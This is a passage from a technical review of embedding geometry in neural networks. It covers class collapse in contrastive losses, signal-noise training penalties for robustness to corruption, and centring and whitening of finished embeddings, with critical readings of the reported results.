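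Requiring embeddings of the same class to stay apart seems riskier than encouraging it with a penalty. *Graph Your Own Prompt* (2025) required a minimum angle between embeddings of the same class and found that large minimum angles lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. It recommends a soft penalty instead.

### Contrastive losses that resist class collapse

A supervised contrastive loss makes each embedding more similar to others of its class than to the rest of the batch. Since it treats every pair within a class as a match, its minimum is full collapse. A self-supervised contrastive loss counts only copies of the same image as a match and pushes all other images apart, including those of the same class. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out what happens when training minimises a mixture:

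loss = (1 − w) · supervised loss + w · self-supervised loss

For m classes with many images each, they prove that the minimum avoids collapse exactly when

w > m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m − 1)τ)))

where τ is the temperature. With ten classes, w must exceed 0.549 at τ = 0.5 and 0.804 at τ = 0.9. At the common setting of τ = 0.1, the bound is only about 0.00015, though w must also exceed one divided by the number of images per class. The proof assumes embeddings with almost as many entries as there are training images. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with only 128 entries, the measured spread still matched the theory.

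Lee and colleagues also prove that for embeddings of length 1, within-class and between-class variance add up to at most 1. This is because the average squared length, which is 1, equals the sum of the two variances and the squared length of the global mean. Once the global mean is zero, any further increase in within-class variance reduces between-class variance.

Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and probed it on 11 datasets. At w = 0, the purely supervised loss, within-class variance was 0.014 and average probe accuracy was 68.0%. At w = 0.5 these were 0.133 and 69.1%, and at w = 1, which ignores the labels, they were 0.830 and 63.1%. The moderate variance did best, but it beat the supervised loss by only about a point, and they give no figure for variation between runs. The best variance was higher, roughly between 0.4 and 0.8,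 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and probed on CIFAR-100. In both experiments, they measured variance at the output of a small projector network, then discarded the projector and probed the layer below it, where the variance may differ.

To address this problem, the earlier *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) adds a self-supervised term that pushes apart only images of the same class. Lee and colleagues object that this term can reach a minimum when members of a class are farther from each other than from other classes. For example, one class could have embeddings at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which puts both class means at the origin. The supervised term penalizes this arrangement, so the objection matters most when the self-supervised term has a large weight.

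### One embedding or two

Tight classes can help out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and hurt transfer, so Harun and colleagues use a different layer for each task. They started by comparing the layers of a VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100. Layers with more collapsed classes were better at OOD detection (correlation +0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60). Depth is an obvious confounder, since later layers differ from earlier ones in much besides collapse.

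Their network has an encoder and a two-layer projector before the head. The nearest-neighbour penalty (α = 0.05) applies to the encoder, whose output is the embedding used for transfer. The projector maps this embedding to a second, more collapsed one, which the head uses for classification and detection. The projector's weights stay frozen in a simplex pattern throughout training, and its output has length 1. This differs from a fixed simplex head, which fixes the target directions of the classes.

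The next table compares the design with plain networks. All figures are percentages. FPR95 is based on the energy score.

| Network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, two-part | Transfer error, plain | Transfer error, two-part | FPR95, plain | FPR95, two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 94.9 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 97.4 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-34 | not reported | 85.5 | not reported | 50.7 | not reported | 70.5 |
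| ViT-Tiny | 68.2 | 68.0 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 83.2 |
| ViT-Small | not reported | 68.7 | not reported | 51.1 | not reported | 82.1 |

Held-out accuracy was roughly preserved, though it fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points in all three comparisons. For VGG17, the drop was 22 of 5,000 test images. If there were 300 images on which one network was right and the other wrong, the one-sided 95% bound would be a drop of about one point, and the result would fail a non-inferiority test with a half-point margin.

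The detection gains are large partly because the plain networks performed so poorly. Guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, about what the plain VGG17 scored. A different detection score might have given a stronger baseline. The foreign data also overlap with the training classes. ImageNet-100 and the pet dataset both include Chihuahuas and boxers, so an ideal detector would accept some of the foreign images.

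Harun and colleagues also varied the VGG17 design one component at a time. A lower NC1 means tighter classes. The first NC1 column and FPR95 are for the projector, and the second NC1 column and transfer error are for the encoder.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Projector NC1 | FPR95 (%) | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4 | 0.39 | 65.1 | 2.18 | 41.9 |
| No entropy penalty | 86.5 | 0.26 | 67.5 | 1.31 | 44.6 |
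| Penalty doubled | 87.0 | 0.43 | 65.9 | 2.86 | 42.6 |
| Trainable projector | 84.9 | 0.50 | 74.0 | 13.95 | 39.4 |
| Projector output not scaled | 87.3 | 0.58 | 68.9 | 1.79 | not reported |
| Batch normalisation | 87.5 | 0.37 | 69.5 | 1.40 | 52.0 |
| One-layer projector | 87.1 | 0.38 | 87.4 | 1.67 | 45.4 |
| Wider projector | 86.5 | 0.32 | 69.7 | 2.34 | 43.3 |
| Fixed simplex head | 86.4 | 0.09 | 69.5 | 3.79 | 57.4 |
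| Squared error loss | 86.0 | 0.47 | 71.8 | 2.27 | 59.6 |

The entropy penalty lowered transfer error by 2.7 points. Error fell on all eight datasets, but the flowers dataset accounted for more than half of the average gain. The full design also changes the normalisation, which isn't a geometric penalty but lowered transfer error by more, 10.1 points. It replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics, and it standardises the weights. Freezing the projector raised accuracy and improved detection but worsened transfer by 2.5 points.

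Harun and colleagues conclude that a single embedding space can't serve both detection and transfer. In all five architectures, the projector's transfer error was 11 to 25 points higher than the encoder's, and its FPR95 was 8 to 23 points lower. The support for this conclusion is empirical, because their proof is about entropy under full collapse and doesn't involve a detector or new classes.

No such theorem could hold for every detector. With 100 classes and 512 entries, the head's null space has at least 412 dimensions. A network could store breed there and keep the classes tight in the remaining directions. This would not change the energy score, and a probe could still read the breed. A nearest-neighbour detector might suffer, because it uses every direction. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) develops a related idea for networks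 trained without labels, and requires collapse only along the directions that matter for a decision.

The trade-off is also weaker between networks than between layers. Across the ten versions in the table, the rank correlation between projector NC1 and FPR95 is below 0.1. The fixed simplex head produced by far the tightest projector embeddings, but its detection was worse than the full design's. Looser encoders transferred somewhat better, with a rank correlation between looseness and error of about −0.3 across nine versions. This is weak evidence because the networks are few and differ in many ways.

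Out-of-distribution detection and transfer can improve in the same layer. Adding the entropy penalty lowered both the encoder's transfer error and its FPR95, which fell from 90.8% to 87.6%. Replacing batch normalisation lowered FPR95 from 93.9% to 87.6%. But an encoder that accepts 88% of out-of-distribution images is still a poor detector, so using separate layers for the two tasks remains sensible for these networks.

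## Training penalties that separate class signal from nuisance variation

A network can keep variation within a class without harming classification if the variation lies in directions that don't distinguish the classes. Blur could then move the embedding of a blood cell image a long way without moving it towards another cell type. Kirti and Zylberberg designed a training penalty to produce this arrangement. It raised accuracy on corrupted images but probably lowered it slightly on clean ones.

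### Signal-noise and signal-signal factorisation

The penalty comes from a theory about populations of neurons, both biological and artificial. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, consider stimuli that vary in a few latent variables, such as the size and position of a shape. Each task divides the stimuli into two groups, for instance large and small shapes. A simple linear readout learns the task from p examples, using the difference between the two groups' mean responses. The average error over many such tasks is

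error = (1/π) · arctan √(π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1)

Here c measures how strongly the responses correlate with the latent variables, and PR is the participation ratio of the responses. The first term shrinks as p grows, so with many examples the error depends only on f and s. Signal-signal factorisation, f, is high when different latent variables change the responses along unrelated directions and by similar amounts. Signal-noise factorisation, s, is high when noise lies outside those directions. With f = 0.8 and unlimited examples, raising s from 4 to 8 lowers the error from 19.6% to 17.5%.

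The proof relies on a Gaussian approximation, but the formula also works well on data that fits the approximation less closely. Across 33 internal representations of a network that locates a mouse's body parts, the formula's predictions accounted for 98.8% of the variance in measured error. In all these tests, however, the readout was trained and tested on examples from the same distribution. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test data with different statistics to future work, so the theory isn't guaranteed to hold for corrupted images.

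### The two penalties

Kirti and Zylberberg replace the latent variables with class labels and compute three matrices from each training batch. Ω has each class's share of the batch on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Φ has one column per class, which is the class mean multiplied by that share. Ψ contains the average product of every pair of embedding entries. If the rows of Z are the N embeddings, and each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

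Φ = ZᵀY/N, Ψ = ZᵀZ/N, Ω = YᵀY/N

The matrix ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ is the part of Ψ that the class means account for. Subtracting it from Ψ leaves the within-class covariance, Σ_W. The two measures are then

s = Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [Tr(Ω) · Tr(ΦᵀΣ_WΦ)]

f = Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [Tr(Ω) · Tr(ΦᵀΦΩ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ)]

where Tr again sums the diagonal entries. Kirti and Zylberberg build one penalty for each:

signal-noise penalty = Tr(ΦᵀΣ_WΦ)

signal-signal penalty = ‖ΦᵀΦ − aI‖²

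Here I is the identity matrix and a sets the target size of its diagonal.

The signal-noise penalty adds up the within-class variance along each class mean, giving more weight to longer means. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the penalty equals 0.125. The variance of 4 along the second coordinate contributes nothing, whereas centre loss would penalise it heavily.

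The signal-signal penalty pushes the class means to be orthogonal and, if the classes are equally common, equal in length. Subtracting the global mean from these means gives the simplex of neural collapse, which ordinary training already approaches. Kirti and Zylberberg suggest that the penalty may therefore add little.

Doubling every embedding multiplies the signal-noise penalty by 16 but doesn't change s, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its embeddings without separating signal from noise. Centre loss has the same problem. Every batch must also contain every class, because Ω otherwise has no inverse. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Kirti and Zylberberg used batches of 1,350 images.

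Neither penalty uses corrupted images. The signal-noise penalty acts on the ordinary variation among training images, and it can help with blur only if doing so also changes how blur moves the embeddings.

### Why the direction of a corruption matters

Suppose a class has its mean at (1, 0), and the head assigns an image to that class when the first coordinate is positive. A corruption moves an embedding 2 units from the mean. If 61% of the squared distance lies along the first coordinate, towards the boundary at zero, the embedding moves 2 × √0.61, or about 1.56, in that direction. It ends at −0.56, and the head misclassifies the image. If the share is 16.3%, the embedding moves only 0.81 towards the boundary and ends at +0.19, so the head still classifies the image correctly.

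If the direction of the corruption is known, a user can also remove the corruption by subtracting each embedding's component along that direction. The corrupted and clean images then have the same embedding. But the class mean also has a component along that direction, so its first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.39 in the first case (a 61% loss of class signal) and to 0.84 in the second (about 16%).

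### Results on blood cells

Kirti and Zylberberg tested the penalties on BloodMNIST, which contains microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They trained ResNet-18 networks with three random seeds per method and tested them on 3,421 images, both clean and with 11 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. All the networks also used weight decay. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations across seeds. The last column is the share of the squared movement caused by corruption that lies in the directions spanned by the class means.

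| Added penalty | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Share in class directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.81 ± 0.04 | 57.93 ± 0.96 | 61.0 |
| Signal-signal | 97.84 ± 0.24 | 57.27 ± 0.91 | 57.9 |
| Signal-noise | 97.43 ± 0.13 | 61.03 ± 0.83 | 16.3 |

The signal-noise penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.1 points on average, with the largest gain, 5.7 points, on defocus blur. Clean accuracy did not rise, so this gain doesn't fit the usual pattern Miller and colleagues described, in which robustness improves because the classifier is better overall. The signal-signal penalty didn't help.

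The fall from 61.0% to 16.3% fits the intended mechanism, but it doesn't show that movement along the class directions shrank. The share would fall just as far if that movement stayed the same and the squared sideways movement grew eightfold. The higher accuracy suggests that the harmful movement did shrink relative to the gaps between classes, though three points is a modest gain for such a large change in the share.

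### The cost on clean images

Kirti and Zylberberg call the clean accuracies "statistically indistinguishable" and say that the gain on corrupted images comes with no measurable loss, but they state in the appendix that they ran no formal tests. A Welch test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, gives a t of about 4.8 and a p-value near 0.03 for the drop in clean accuracy from 97.81% to 97.43%. For the gain on corrupted images, it gives a t of about 4.2 and a p-value near 0.01. Three seeds are few for either comparison, but it would be odd to accept the gain on this evidence and dismiss the drop.

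Validation accuracy drops by a similar amount, from 98.4% to 98.1%, even though Kirti and Zylberberg chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy on those images. On the test set, errors rise by about 13, from 75 to 88. Given the variation between seeds, a loss of about 0.6 points is plausible, so the penalty would fail a non-inferiority test with a half-point margin.

The tradeoff may still be worthwhile. For a laboratory whose corrupted images resemble those in the benchmark, the penalty would reduce total errors if more than about 11% of its images were corrupted.

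### A complication from CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, adding the signal-noise penalty to weight decay raised validation accuracy from 72.2% to 73.0%, while adding the signal-signal penalty left it almost unchanged at 72.1%. The test results followed the same pattern. When Kirti and Zylberberg trained networks on images with weak changes in colour and brightness and tested them on images with strong ones, the networks with both weight decay and the signal-noise penalty lost the least accuracy.

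But the signal-signal penalty produced the highest values of both f and s. According to the formula, its networks should have had the lowest error, but they did not. Kirti and Zylberberg suggest that this penalty constrains the network too tightly and that the signal-noise penalty strikes a better balance. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The result also means that a higher s is not a reliable sign of a better network.

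The theory may not fit this setting well, because it describes a difference-of-means readout averaged over many tasks, while these networks have a head trained for one task. A more direct test of the explanation would be to train with the signal-noise penalty at several strengths and compare s with accuracy each time.

### Removing the corruption directions

Kirti and Zylberberg next tried to remove the corruption from the finished embeddings. They subtracted each clean image's embedding from the embedding of its corrupted version, pooled these differences over all 55 combinations of corruption and severity, and found the directions in which they varied most. They then projected these directions out of the corrupted test embeddings and classified the results with the original head.

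In networks trained with the signal-noise penalty, removing ten directions estimated on validation images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%. Removing more directions gradually reduced the benefit. In the other networks, the same step lowered accuracy.

The two-dimensional example doesn't predict that harm, because removal there corrects the misclassified point in the first case, moving it from −0.56 to +0.39. The harm probably comes from removing too many directions. The means of eight classes span at most eight directions, and most of the corruption's variation in the baseline networks lies among them, so removing ten could delete much of what the head uses.

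It is less obvious why removing mostly sideways movement should help the other networks. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* that, for a simple linear model with a penalty on the logits, the best achievable accuracy doesn't depend on the amount of noise orthogonal to the signal. But their training data includes that noise. The blood-cell head was trained without the corruptions, so it may have weights in directions along which its training images hardly varied, and movement in those directions would then change the logits.

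The projection has several limits:

- It needs clean and corrupted versions of the same images. The directions are also largely specific to each corruption, so examples of blur may not help with a change in brightness.
- Kirti and Zylberberg don't report clean accuracy after the projection. A system that can't tell which images are corrupted would have to project all of them, and the class signal would lose something each time.
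- The figure of ten directions comes from the best point on the test curve, so the gain may be slightly too high.

Directions estimated from the test images gave 76.4%, seven points more than those estimated from validation images. Kirti and Zylberberg attribute the gap to the independence of the two sets, but it is surprisingly large for ten directions estimated without labels from thousands of images. They also state in the appendix that they corrupted only the test set, which conflicts with their description of a corrupted validation set.

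### Covariance alignment and other relatives

An older method, correlation alignment or CORAL, also uses covariance to deal with a change of setting. Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds this term to the training loss:

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of embeddings from the original and new settings, d is the number of entries in an embedding, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The images from the new setting need no labels. An earlier linear version transforms the embeddings from the original setting before the classifier is trained. According to *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), one limitation of CORAL is that it captures only second-order statistics.

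CORAL also doesn't distinguish class signal from nuisance variation. Suppose two classes have means at 1 and −1 on a line, each with a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 1.25 if the classes are equally common, but 0.61 if 90% of the images in the new setting belong to one class. CORAL would penalise this difference even though the images within each class look the same. The signal-noise penalty avoids the problem by using labels to separate the two kinds of variation, and it needs no images from the new setting.

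When no images from the new setting are available, researchers can instead use CORAL to align several training settings with one another. The results are mixed:

| Comparison | Ordinary training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, earlier figures | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| PACS, rerun | 84.1 | 82.9 |
| VLCS, earlier figures | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| VLCS, rerun | 74.5 | 75.6 |

These percentages are accuracies on settings left out of training, from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). VLCS combines four collections of photographs. In the rerun, CORAL still improved accuracy on VLCS but reduced it on PACS. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), CORAL averaged 67.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. Nearly all of that gap came from one benchmark, TerraIncognita, where CORAL scored 29.5% and ordinary training 34.5%.

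*CCAR* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. It assigns each class its own embedding entries and penalises the squared activation in all the others, so it suppresses variation that the signal-noise penalty would leave alone. Among five geometric penalties compared on CIFAR-100 at a noise level of 90%, this one had the highest probe accuracy, 74.2%. The next best, which penalised the ratio of activity outside the class's entries to activity inside them, reached 73.3%.

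### Nuisance variation that predicts the label

The signal-noise penalty counts anything that shifts the class means as signal, even a background that merely correlates with the class. Suppose a water background moves a bird's embedding by +1 along the second coordinate and a land background moves it by −1. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, the background adds 0.9 to that coordinate of their class mean, and the penalty counts this shift as signal.

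*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) proves, for a linear Gaussian model, that ordinary training to minimise the prediction loss leaves the embedding sensitive to a nuisance variable that helps predict the training labels. A motivating example is a chest X-ray classifier whose training data contains scanner artefacts that correlate with certain diagnoses.

*The Matching Principle* (2026) proposes as a general rule that a penalty must cover the directions in which embeddings will move after deployment. If it penalises the wrong direction, error cannot fall below a certain level. When the right directions are unknown, the paper suggests penalising all directions equally as a default.

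One way to find those directions is to compare inputs that should have the same label. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs such as the same bird on land and on water. It finds the directions in which the paired embeddings differ most, projects those directions out and trains a new head. This resembles Kirti and Zylberberg's projection, except that the new head can adjust to what remains.

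On a version of Waterbirds with 240 such pairs, the projection raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. The embeddings came from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text without a signal-noise penalty. So a projection may not need the penalty to work, at least when the head is retrained and the nuisance is fairly simple. Retraining the baseline's head after removing the corruption directions would be a useful check on the blood-cell result.

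Bai and colleagues also show that the projection helps less when the pairs miss a direction. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues to the type of car. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. With 256 pairs, the projection raised this to 56.7% when only the background varied, 43.8% when only the object varied, and 71.9% when half the pairs varied the background and half varied the object. Using only background pairs lowered accuracy when the object cue changed, from 76.0% to 68.4%, perhaps because the new head relied more on the object. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that removing a cue can lower held-out accuracy.

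## Centring and whitening finished embeddings

Finished embeddings often cluster in a few directions, which is called anisotropy; an even spread in all directions is called isotropy. A user can subtract the mean or equalise the variances without retraining the network. This makes cosine similarity much more informative for some models but makes little difference for others, and it can do serious damage when the mean or variances come from too few examples.

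### Why crowding spoils cosine similarity

The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), from the earlier example of centring, have a cosine similarity of 0.98, mostly because of what they have in common. Centring removes that common part, so the similarity falls to −1 and reflects how they differ.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports the average cosine between pairs of embeddings, using 2,000 random embeddings from each of seven language models. The average was 0.997 for GPT-2, 0.821 for BERT and 0.059 for word2vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed embedding. When embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between two random ones equals the squared length of the mean embedding. For GPT-2, this leaves about 0.3% of the embeddings' squared length to distinguish one text from another.

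Embeddings can have a low average cosine and still be spread unevenly. The points (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1) have a mean of zero, so centring leaves them unchanged. But the variance of the first coordinate is 25 times that of the second, and the cosine between (5, 1) and (5, −1) is 0.92.

Some crowding comes from how people use a model. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) added audio to a frozen model that embeds text, images and video. The frozen model's caption embeddings had an average cosine of 0.946 when the captions went in as bare text, but only 0.61 to 0.64 in the chat format its developers had used in training.

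### The transformations

All the common transformations start by subtracting the mean m. Most also use the covariance matrix Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal of Λ contains the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along those directions.

| Transformation | New embedding | What the user must estimate | Information lost | Can a refitted head undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
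| Centring | z − m | Mean | None | Yes |
| Per-dimension standardisation | (z_j − m_j)/s_j for each entry j | Mean and standard deviation of each entry | None | Yes |
| All-but-the-Top | z − m without its components along the top k principal directions | Mean and k directions | Everything along those directions | No |
| Full whitening | Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(z − m) | Mean and full covariance | None if all directions remain | Yes, if all directions remain |
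| ZCA whitening | UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(z − m) | Mean and full covariance | None if all directions remain | Yes, if all directions remain |

The "yes" entries follow from the earlier argument about invertible maps, except that the head's constants must also change from b to b + Wm to make up for the subtracted mean. If the old head is kept, accuracy can fall sharply.

Standardisation ignores correlations between entries. Suppose two entries each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Standardisation leaves them as they are, although the variance is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. Whitening divides the values along each diagonal by their standard deviation, 1.38 or 0.32, which makes both variances 1. Tonmoy and colleagues chose standardisation anyway, because their users can shorten an embedding by keeping only its first entries. Standardisation works equally well before or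 after shortening, whereas full whitening mixes the entries.

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed All-but-the-Top, which removes the k directions in which word embeddings vary most, because those directions tend to dominate cosine similarity. Ono and colleagues object that the method discards information and that the user has to choose k separately for each model. If the top direction separates the classes, removing it merges them.

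ZCA whitening is full whitening followed by a rotation back towards the original axes. Ono and colleagues prefer it because, of all whitening transformations, it moves the embeddings the least in average squared distance. But rotation doesn't change cosines or distances, so any other full whitening would have given the same results for their purposes, which depend on cosines.

Some methods whiten embeddings implicitly. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, describes a linear probe that computes θᵀΣ⁻¹z, where θ is the difference between two class means. This equals the inner product of θ and z after multiplying both by Σ^(−1/2), so whitening beforehand would add nothing. The Mahalanobis distance used in detection and some methods for erasing an attribute include a similar step.

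### Small eigenvalues and small samples

Whitening divides the embedding's component along each principal direction by the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, so it stretches the directions with the least variance the most. Suppose an embedding has one useful direction with a standard deviation of 1 and 99 directions of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The useful direction accounts for 99% of the average squared distance between embeddings. After whitening, all 100 directions have equal variance, so the useful direction accounts for only 1%.

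Estimation error makes this worse. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and a user estimates the covariance of 768-entry embeddings from 1,000 examples. For Gaussian data, the smallest estimated eigenvalue will be about

(1 − √(768/1000))² ≈ 0.015

Whitening then stretches new embeddings about eightfold in a direction that needed no change. With 100,000 examples, the number Ono and colleagues use, the smallest estimate would be about 0.83 and the stretch would be only 10%.

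When there are fewer examples than entries in each embedding, such as 100 examples in 768 dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero, and whitening the remaining directions makes all the examples equally far apart. Whitening likewise turns any triangle in a plane into an equilateral one, even if two corners are photographs of the same dog and the third is a lorry. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) argues that whitening data before training a model on it can reduce or prevent generalisation, although it usually speeds up learning and helps models use low-variance directions.

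One remedy is to add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue. Ono and colleagues use 0.001, which reduces the stretch along a direction with eigenvalue 0.000001 from a factor of 1,000 to about 32. The right constant depends on the scale of the embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 with 768 entries, the average eigenvalue is at most 0.0013, so the same ε would weaken the whitening of almost every direction.

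Another remedy is to discard the smallest directions. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened the 4,096-entry embeddings of Llama-2-7B to choose training examples for language models. It tested keeping seven different numbers of directions, from 128 to 4,096, and 768 worked best. According to the paper, the best number can vary between tasks, so users have one more setting to tune. Later classifiers also can't use the discarded directions.

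### Word and sentence similarity

Ono and colleagues compared cosine similarities with human similarity ratings for pairs of words or sentences. The table gives rank correlations for five of their seven models. WordSim-353 contains word pairs, and STS-B contains sentence pairs. SimCSE-BERT is BERT with further contrastive training.

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | WordSim-353, before → after | STS-B, before → after |
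|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

GPT-2 was the most anisotropic model and gained the most, but anisotropy doesn't predict the results for sentences well, since RoBERTa gained nothing and BERT got worse. Ono and colleagues suggest that the contrastive models may have lost accuracy because the covariance came from Wikipedia text, unlike the data those models were trained for. Another possibility is that contrastive training had already made the cosines meaningful, and whitening disturbed them. The comparison also doesn't separate centring from rescaling, and centring alone might account for much of GPT-2's gain, given its enormous shared component.

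The choice can change conclusions that rest on cosines. Ono and colleagues also ran ten tests of association, such as whether names of musical instruments lie closer to pleasant words than names of weapons do. Whitening changed the statistical significance of 22 of the 70 results, removing 12 significant associations and creating 10. In GPT-2, the effect for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to +1.05, which agrees with psychologists' findings in people. For most of the other associations, it is harder to say whether the original or the whitened result is right.

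Whitening doesn't always make such a difference. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho, 2026) uses embeddings to compare the word lists of patients and healthy people. It reports that repeating the analysis with ZCA whitening changed the results only slightly.

### Retrieval

In *Fusion Embedding*, the task is to find the right caption for a sound. Recall at 10 is the share of sounds with a correct caption among the ten nearest. Standardising the caption embeddings raised recall from 0.475 to 0.590 with bare text, in a small test on about 4,000 clips. With the native chat format, recall rose only from 0.593 to 0.626, in a run with 131,000 training pairs. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the set-ups differ, but we would expect a smaller gain with the native format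 because its embeddings are less anisotropic.

Tonmoy and colleagues standardise only the caption embeddings and then train the audio part of the system to match them, so whitening changes the training target rather than just transforming finished embeddings. They used one random seed and treat differences below about two points as ties. The 3.3-point gain is above that threshold.

The input format mattered much more than whitening. In runs of equal length on the same 131,000 pairs, switching from bare text to the chat format raised recall from 0.481 to 0.626. Recall with the chat format was 0.593 even without whitening. A user who finds severe anisotropy should therefore check the input format before trying to correct the geometry.

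### Clustering

In *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks*, Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026) computed a 128-entry embedding for every resident of the Netherlands from records of family, household, work, school and neighbourhood ties. They clustered the residents by dividing the space into fixed cones of roughly equal size and assigning each person to the nearest cone. Fewer than 5% of the clusters contained more than half the population until the embeddings were whitened, which made the clusters almost equal in size.

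Evenly sized clusters help divide up computation, but random assignment would also produce them. Pial and colleagues therefore checked whether whitening preserved the relations between people. For 2009, the correlation between cosine similarities before and after whitening was 0.70, so the old similarities explain only about half the variance of the new ones. For later years it was 0.44 to 0.52, but those figures also include the effect of aligning each year's embeddings with those of 2009.

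The clusters also seem less stable over time after whitening. In later years, 5% to 7% of people were still in their 2009 cluster, down from 30% to 35% without whitening. Much of this drop may come from cluster size. If people were randomly assigned to about 100 equal clusters, 1% would stay in the same cluster by chance. If half the population shares five clusters, at least 5% would. Relative to these baselines, the clusters are roughly five to seven times as stable as chance both with and without whitening.

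It remains unclear whether the whitened clusters are more informative, because Pial and colleagues used unwhitened embeddings for their 13 prediction tasks, such as income and divorce.

### Adapting text models to a specialised field

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *REZE*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained four text-embedding models on a mixture of datasets from finance, chemistry or programming, then fine-tuned each on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples of a target task. For one baseline, they estimated a ZCA whitening from the same few examples and applied it to the finished embeddings.

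Whitening lowered the average score in all 24 comparisons on finance and chemistry. With 100 chemistry examples, the average for one model, E5, fell from 0.767 to 0.438. On programming tasks, whitening raised the average in 10 of 12 comparisons, but mainly because of StackOverflowQA, where it raised the score every time. On the other two programming datasets, it lowered the score in 20 of 24 comparisons.

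Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute the loss from whitening to unfamiliar subject matter and to statistics estimated from too little data. The finance results don't rule out the second explanation, even though the loss was larger with 1,000 examples than with 100 for all four models. A typical embedding has close to 1,000 entries, and when the number of examples is that close to the number of entries, the smallest eigenvalues are estimated far too low. Estimating the whitening from a much larger set of unlabelled finance texts would be a better test.

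REZE is a regulariser that finds directions in which the average embeddings of the different training datasets lie far apart. It shrinks those differences in the original model's embeddings, then penalises the new model for departing from these adjusted embeddings. With 100 finance examples, E5 scored 0.772 with this penalty and 0.627 without it. The penalty also at least doubled a measure of isotropy, which is how evenly embeddings spread across directions, so a more even spread can accompany better performance. Some of the gain may come simply from keeping the embeddings near those of the original model.

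### Is an even spread worth having?

The case for an even spread is strongest when a system compares embeddings by cosine or distance, because a few directions with large values can then hide useful differences in the others. A classifier with its own head needs an even spread less, because the head can give a large weight to a direction with small values.

Whitening can also shrink embeddings along the direction that separates the classes. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The total variance is then 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by √10, so the gap between the means falls from 6 to 1.9 while the spread along the second coordinate stays the same. The ratio of the squared gap to the total within-class variance drops from 18 to 3.3. A refitted linear head can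 still separate the classes as well as before, but a nearest-neighbour classifier will make more mistakes.

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against whitening for classification, based on its experiments. For sentence similarity, its results vary between models, and it conjectures that whitening helps only before fine-tuning. On STS-B, whitening improved GPT-2's results and worsened SimCSE-BERT's, which fits the conjecture, but it also worsened ordinary BERT's, which does not.

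*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), by Rudman and Eickhoff, reports that anisotropy can help performance. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models with I-STAR, a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy. Higher isotropy tended to hurt performance, and reducing it improved results on most tasks and models. They also found that an older penalty on cosine similarity moved the mean to zero without evening out the variances.

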